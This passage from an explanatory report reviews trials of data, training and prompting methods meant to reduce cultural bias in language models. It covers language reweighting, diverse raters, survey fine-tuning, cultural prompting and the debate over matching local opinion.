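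## Trials of remedies: data, training and prompts

Developers can try to reduce cultural bias at each stage that might cause it, by changing the text a model is trained on, the people who rate its answers or the examples used to fine-tune it. Users can also change the prompt. This costs almost nothing compared with new pretraining, but a prompt can only draw on what the model learned in training.

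### Repeating text in scarce languages

The simplest change to pretraining is to use existing text in different proportions. If *q* is a language's share of the corpus and *p* is its share of the text the model trains on, developers often set

*p* ∝ *q*^*s*,

with *s* between 0 and 1. They raise each share to the power *s* and rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. This reverses the sharpening that typicality bias can cause, where the power is greater than 1.

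Suppose three languages make up 90, 9 and 1 per cent of a corpus. With *s* = 0.5, the square roots of these shares are 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.349, gives new shares of about 70, 22 and 7 per cent. The last column of the table shows how many times the model trains on the smallest language's text if it trains on as much text as the corpus contains.

| *s* | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Times the smallest language's text is used |
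|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 28% | 15% | 15 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which covers mixtures of up to 200 languages, uses a sampling exponent of 0.3. Common Crawl has about 4,100 times as many English pages as Tagalog pages. This exponent would reduce that ratio to 12, but each Tagalog page would then be sampled about 340 times as often as each English page. A model trained on the same pages so often may memorize them instead of learning how the language works.

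*UniMax* (2023) proposes dividing training as equally as possible between languages without using any language's text more than a set number of times. With a limit of four, the smallest language in the example would get 4 per cent of training, the middle one 36 per cent and the largest 60 per cent. The limit reduces the risk of memorization, but it gives the smallest language a smaller share than an exponent of 0.5 would.

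Repetition cannot add anything the pages lack. In Uyghur, for example, it would simply repeat the state-media pages along with the rest.

### Collecting text and building national models

New text can fill gaps in training data, and several countries have projects to build their own models. Tao and colleagues mention a Swedish version of GPT from AI Sweden and a Japanese government project that aims to reduce cultural and linguistic bias. In Poland, the open-source initiative SpeakLeash develops language technology for Polish, including the model Bielik.

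Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared Bielik with an American and a Chinese model on a survey question about religion. The latest wave of the World Values Survey has no Polish data, so they used Slovakia as a substitute. Bielik matched Slovak respondents more closely than the other two models did, but it also matched Chinese and American respondents more closely. It may simply be better at adapting its answers to a described person. The three models also differ in size and later training, so the comparison cannot show what Bielik's Polish training text contributed. To measure that, developers would have to train the same model with and without the text.

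The earlier comparison of Indian models with the foreign models they were built from found that further training on Indian languages did not reliably add knowledge of India. One reason may be that the content of the text matters more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Jinnai in which a model fine-tuned on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms did better than one fine-tuned on Japanese text reflecting Western norms. Training a model on English web pages translated into Japanese would expose it to the language but not to Japanese norms.

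### Choosing different raters

If raters pass their tastes on to a model, a more varied group of raters might help. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider, then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model.

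Preferences among models differed by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, while Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia and PaLM 2 four places lower in the United States. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because rankings based on only 100 people varied a great deal. People also disagreed when they asked the same thing, so differences in subject cannot explain all the disagreement. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants wrote nearly identical prompts about whether God exists.

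To test how much the choice of raters matters, Kirk and colleagues drew random groups from their American and British samples. Each group chose the model it had rated highest on average, and the researchers calculated how well that model suited everyone else. Larger groups usually made better choices for the whole population than smaller ones. In the American sample, all-male groups chose worse for the population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population on average than representative groups did, but worse for non-white people.

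No model suited most people. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45 per cent chance of winning against up to three others. Better sampling can make the choice of a single model fairer, but many people would still prefer another.

PRISM shows that this kind of data need not be expensive. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay totalled about £16,000. But all spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. The experiment with groups of raters also involved choosing between finished models, not training a new one.

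### Giving raters something to choose between

Raters with different preferences cannot express them if all the answers they see are alike. Suppose a model suggests idli for breakfast 5 per cent of the time. If it writes four answers independently, the chance that at least one mentions idli is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 per cent. If earlier training has already reduced idli to 0.6 per cent, the chance is about 2 per cent. A rater from Chennai who would always choose idli could not do so in about 98 of every 100 comparisons. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, notes more generally that preference training works only on answers that someone or something has generated, which limits the behaviour it can teach.

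Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured the problem with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for help with writing or travel, and chose between four answers to each. Two answers reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's usual answer. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the values in the models' answers.

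People's choices spread widely along both dimensions of the cultural map. When the models answered in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular and self-expression region, which contained only 41 per cent of the people's scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. The main analysis may somewhat exaggerate the gap between people and models, because it leaves out every case in which a person chose the usual Llama answer.

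When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, on average, and at least one reflected survival values 30 per cent. The researchers then had the model write all four together, instructing it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." This raised the figures to 60 and 53 per cent. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

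They tested whether the change helps a model learn a rater's values, using opening prompts from PRISM. GPT-4o played a rater who always preferred answers expressing one kind of value, such as more traditional ones. When Llama models learned from independently written answers, they expressed the chosen value more strongly than their original versions only about half the time, close to chance, even when the answers came from PRISM's 21 different models. The figure was around 70 to 90 per cent when the answers came from a single Llama model that had been given a one-sentence instruction to vary them.

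In this test, GPT-4o rated the answers according to clearly defined preferences and also assessed the results. Human ratings would be less consistent. The test shows that models can learn minority preferences from varied answers, but it does not show how well a chatbot would serve a mixed population.

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1 per cent in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where raters disagree instead of recording one person's choice as the right answer. The main cost is labour, with pay ranging from 28 to 90 US dollars an hour depending on country and education. The dataset is also limited to five countries.

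### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning on examples from a neglected group is cheaper, but it can shift a bias from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik, which has 11 billion parameters, and the Chinese Qwen3-4B this way. They also tested Google's Gemma 3 12B but did not fine-tune it, because the software they ran it on gave no access to its parameters.

They described 63 kinds of people, or personas, by country, sex, age group and education, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Each model answered one question 100 times for each persona: how important God is in the person's life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). The researchers compared these answers with those of real people of the same description in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. Their measure was the normalized Wasserstein distance,

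*W* = (1/9) Σ |*F*_people(*k*) − *F*_model(*k*)|, summed over *k* = 1 to 9,

where *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at or below *k*. Unlike an average, the measure takes account of how the answers are spread. In the earlier example of a country split evenly between 1 and 9, a model that always answers 5 would have a distance of 4/9, or 0.44.

| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
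|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its home country or the substitute for it, and the Chinese model did worst on Chinese people. It answered 7 or 8 for most personas, whereas 52 per cent of Chinese respondents answered 1.

Czolgowski and Iyasele's description of Gemma does not fit the table. They write that it answered 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country. Chinese respondents averaged 2.8, so a constant answer of 7 would give a distance of at least (7 − 2.8)/9 = 0.47. Either Gemma gave much lower answers for Chinese personas than the description suggests, or the table's figure of 0.199 is wrong.

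For the fine-tuning, the researchers chose the five personas on which each model did worst. Bielik's five were all American and Qwen's were all Chinese. The training examples paired survey questions on other subjects, such as politics and family, with the most common answer from people who fit the persona. The researchers left out every question about religion so that a model could not improve by memorizing the answer. Bielik was trained on 1,180 examples, which took under 14 minutes on a single processor.

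| Fine-tuned model | Personas | Average change in distance | Closer | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 5 American targets | −16.8% | 5 | 0 |
| Bielik | 12 other American | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Bielik | 23 Slovak | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| Bielik | 23 Chinese | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |
| Qwen | 5 Chinese targets | +13.9% | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen | 18 other Chinese | +27.6% | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen | 23 Slovak | +1.6% | 9 | 10 |
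| Qwen | 17 American | −13.5% | 15 | 1 |

Bielik improved on all five of its targets but got worse on nearly all the Chinese personas. After training, the five personas on which it did worst were all Chinese and mostly over 65. The 50 per cent rise in distance for the Chinese personas, from 0.17 to 0.25, looks so large partly because the starting distance was small. The new distance is still below that for the American personas. Across all 63 personas, the average distance rose slightly, from about 0.23 to 0.25. The changes for different countries almost cancelled out in the researchers' overall test of side effects, which found nothing statistically significant.

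Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik learned how Americans of a certain description answer surveys and applied this to religion. But the other American personas did not improve on average, and Qwen moved further from Chinese opinion after training on Chinese answers. A simpler explanation is that training taught both models to choose higher numbers. That would move Bielik closer to religious Americans and Qwen away from secular Chinese people, as happened. The researchers could check this by reversing the scale, so that 1 means "very important". They suggest that Qwen failed because it was smaller or because of its earlier preference training, but did not test either explanation.

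The trial used only one survey question, so the side effects may be larger or smaller for other subjects. It still gives developers good reason to check every group after fine-tuning, including groups they did not mean to affect.

### Teaching a model when culture matters

Bielik's fine-tuning moved its answers in the same direction for very different people. In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training models on pairs of sentences with gaps. One sentence contains a cultural cue, such as "A representative Korean dessert drink ___". The other, such as "Alone at home, drinking ___", has no explicit cue. The model scores both sikhye (a sweet Korean rice drink) and espresso in each gap.

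The score is the log-probability of the drink in the sentence minus its log-probability with no sentence before it, so it measures how much the sentence raises the drink's chances. Training then reduces three penalties:

1. In the sentence with a cue, the penalty is −log σ((*s*_local − *s*_other)/τ), which shrinks as the local drink's score rises above the other's. Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant.
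2. In the sentence without a cue, the penalty is ((*s*_local − *s*_other)/κ)², which is zero when the two scores are equal. Again, κ is a constant.
3. A third penalty discourages the gap between the scores in the sentence without a cue from moving far from its original value.

A model cannot satisfy the first two by favouring sikhye everywhere, because the same drinks appear in both sentences.

Lee and colleagues tested four models in ten languages, on sentences and names that had not appeared in training. In sentences with a cue, the average Cultural Bias Score, which measures how often a Western item outscores a local one, fell from 43 to 24. In sentences without a cue, it was 50.2, almost exactly even. Two older methods, which try to treat groups equally in every context, did worse. One of them reduced the score for Llama 3.1 8B in Korean sentences with a cue from 47 to 21, but it also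 reduced the score without a cue from 49 to 22, because the model had started to favour Korean items regardless of context.

The effect on general ability was small, with Llama's score on five standard tests falling by at most 0.38 percentage points. Results varied more between models and languages. On the five languages in the main comparison, the average score with a cue fell from 33 to 9 for Llama but only from 45 to 32 for Gemma 3 12B. In sentences without a cue, the average was even, but scores for individual languages ranged from 36 to 59, showing some imbalance in both directions.

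A lower bias score does not guarantee that users will see the local item. Suppose the Korean sentence raises the probability of "espresso" from 1 to 2 per cent and that of "sikhye" from 0.01 to 1 per cent. "Sikhye" gets the higher score because its probability rose a hundredfold, but the model is still twice as likely to write "espresso". Lee and colleagues used this kind of score for testing as well as training, so their figures are not comparable with those from the original Arabic study, which used plain probabilities.

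The method handles only explicit cultural cues and compares one local culture at a time with the West. Lee and colleagues also trained a separate version for each language, so the trial does not show how a single chatbot would handle ten cultures at once. Balancing local and Western answers evenly when there is no cue is also a choice of standard. Someone writing in Korean about a drink at home may well expect a Korean drink, even if the sentence does not mention Korea.

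### Naming a country in the prompt

Users can supply a cue themselves, without training the model. Tao and colleagues tested this method, which they call cultural prompting. They repeated their survey of five OpenAI models, but told each one to answer as an average human being born and living in a particular country. Distances in the table are again in units of their cultural map.

| Model | Average distance without a country | Average distance with a country | Countries that improved |
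|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

The gains were largest where the default was most wrong. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The model had evidently learned a good deal about Jordanian values, but its answers did not reflect this until the prompt mentioned Jordan. A lack of data is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the default.

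The same prompt made GPT-4o worse for 29 per cent of countries. Its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. GPT-4o was already close to both countries without the prompt, so the prompt had more room to worsen the match than to improve it. That does not explain Taiwan, where the distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94. Users cannot easily tell whether the prompt will improve or worsen the results for their own country.

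Daryani and colleagues also found that naming the country helped newer models, but both studies looked at survey answers. Tao and colleagues note that cultural prompting might work differently in longer writing or more complicated tasks.

### Asking for several answers at once

Another kind of prompt is meant to produce variety rather than target a particular culture. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who measured typicality bias, call it verbalized sampling. They ask the model for five possible responses, each with a probability, and tell it to sample them at random from the full range. In a variant, they ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

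Zhang and colleagues argue that a model with mode collapse gives the most typical reply to any kind of request. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", that reply is one well-known joke, but for a request for a range of jokes with probabilities, it is a varied list, which can resemble the range the model learned in pretraining. When the researchers asked directly for the name of an American state, the answers were mostly a few states, like California and Texas. When they asked for a range of answers with probabilities instead, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the 50 states closely matched how often each state appears in a large public training corpus.

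In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompts and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7 per cent. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and larger models benefited more than smaller ones. In the team's tests, it did not reduce factual accuracy or safety. However, it makes output longer, and quality falls if the prompt asks for too many responses at once.

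These experiments did not test cultural fairness. If verbalized sampling works perfectly, it restores the proportions of the training text, including any skew towards Western breakfasts. In the earlier example, preference training cut idli from 5 to 0.6 per cent, and verbalized sampling could at best restore the 5 per cent. The benefit also depends on how an app uses the list of responses. An app that picks one according to the stated probabilities will show idli once in 20 requests, while an app that shows the whole list may include idli every time.

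Verbalized sampling, like the prompts that improved models' play in Wason's number game, has no lasting effect on the model, but it could affect later training. Song lists it among the ways to generate varied answers for preference training, which would give raters more to choose between.

### Whether a model should match local opinion

Several of these trials rate a model as better when its answers are closer to those of local people. That goal is controversial because local opinion can be discriminatory. In the World Values Survey, 91 per cent of New Zealanders said that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23 per cent of respondents in Tajikistan. GPT-3.5 also said that it is never justified. A model that matched opinion in Tajikistan would give a worse answer by most people's moral standards and by those of international law.

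Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether models with less Western values produce more answers that violate human rights. They asked five models survey questions, and three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. In the table, a higher Western alignment figure means that a model matched Western countries more closely than others.

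| Model | Western alignment | Violations: Universal Declaration | Violations: Southeast Asian declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that BLOOM and Qwen, the least WEIRD models, were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely than GPT-4 to violate human rights. Qwen's rate was almost identical to that of GPT-3.5, the most Western of the five models. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of all under the Southeast Asian declaration. Such a mixed pattern across only five models is weak evidence that reducing a Western bias causes violations. BLOOM was also an older model, and a model that understands a question poorly may agree with offensive statements for reasons unrelated to culture.

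Some of the violations are clear, as when BLOOM and Llama 3 agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. Others are doubtful. The judges counted it as a violation to say that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in a country's elections, although a person could say this as a criticism. The judges agreed with the final human labels on 91 per cent of a sample of 150 answers, but a judge that never found a violation would be right about 86 per cent of the time if 14 per cent of answers were violations.

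The survey results from Tajikistan are enough to raise the objection, whatever these rates are. One reply is that reporting an opinion is different from endorsing it. A model can accurately report what Tajik respondents said, which is useful to a researcher or an aid worker, and still tell a user that domestic violence is wrong. In cultural prompting, a model answers as a described person, so it can succeed in that test without giving the same opinions as advice.

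Another reply is to let models vary only within limits. Zhou and colleagues suggest Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write down principles, which could include human rights, and an AI model uses them to criticize and revise answers for training. The researchers expect this to help only partly, as their own checks illustrate. The two people who labelled the sample disagreed on 12 per cent of the answers. One disagreement was over whether it violates anyone's rights to say that you would not want drug addicts as neighbours. Regional charters share most of the Universal Declaration's principles, but the African charter gives more weight to collective rights.

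Pluralists object to the assumption that each country has one opinion to match. Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe two groups of users who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One group wants a reply that draws on their faith, and the other wants a secular one. Neither reply harms anyone, so the developer doesn't need to decide which is right. The developer could adapt the reply to each user, or vary replies in proportion to what people prefer. If there has to be a single policy, a voting rule could combine the preferences.

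These methods still need limits. If a model varied its answers in proportion to Tajik opinion, most of those answers would not rule out wife-beating. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences can work against their own interests, for example when they want a chatbot to seem more human than is good for them. They recommend that developers disclose disagreements between individuals before combining their preferences, because an average can hide a bias towards the people who already have the most influence.

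### Guessing a user's values from their country

An app could apply cultural prompting by reading a user's location and adding the country to every request. This would save users from typing it themselves, but it would treat each of them as an average citizen. In all five countries that Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed, many people preferred secular answers and many preferred traditional ones. If 60 per cent of a country's people wanted a religious reply to news of a loss, an app that always gave one there would disappoint the other 40 per cent.

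More detailed profiles may not help much. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Hu and Collier, who found that characteristics such as age, gender and education explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. A profile built from these characteristics might make a model sound more confident about a user without making it much more accurate.

An app can avoid most of this guesswork by using cues the user provides and, when there are none, asking or offering a range of answers. A wrong guess about breakfast does little harm, but if a woman in Tajikistan asks what to do about a violent husband, a chatbot that assumes she shares the majority's view could leave her without help.
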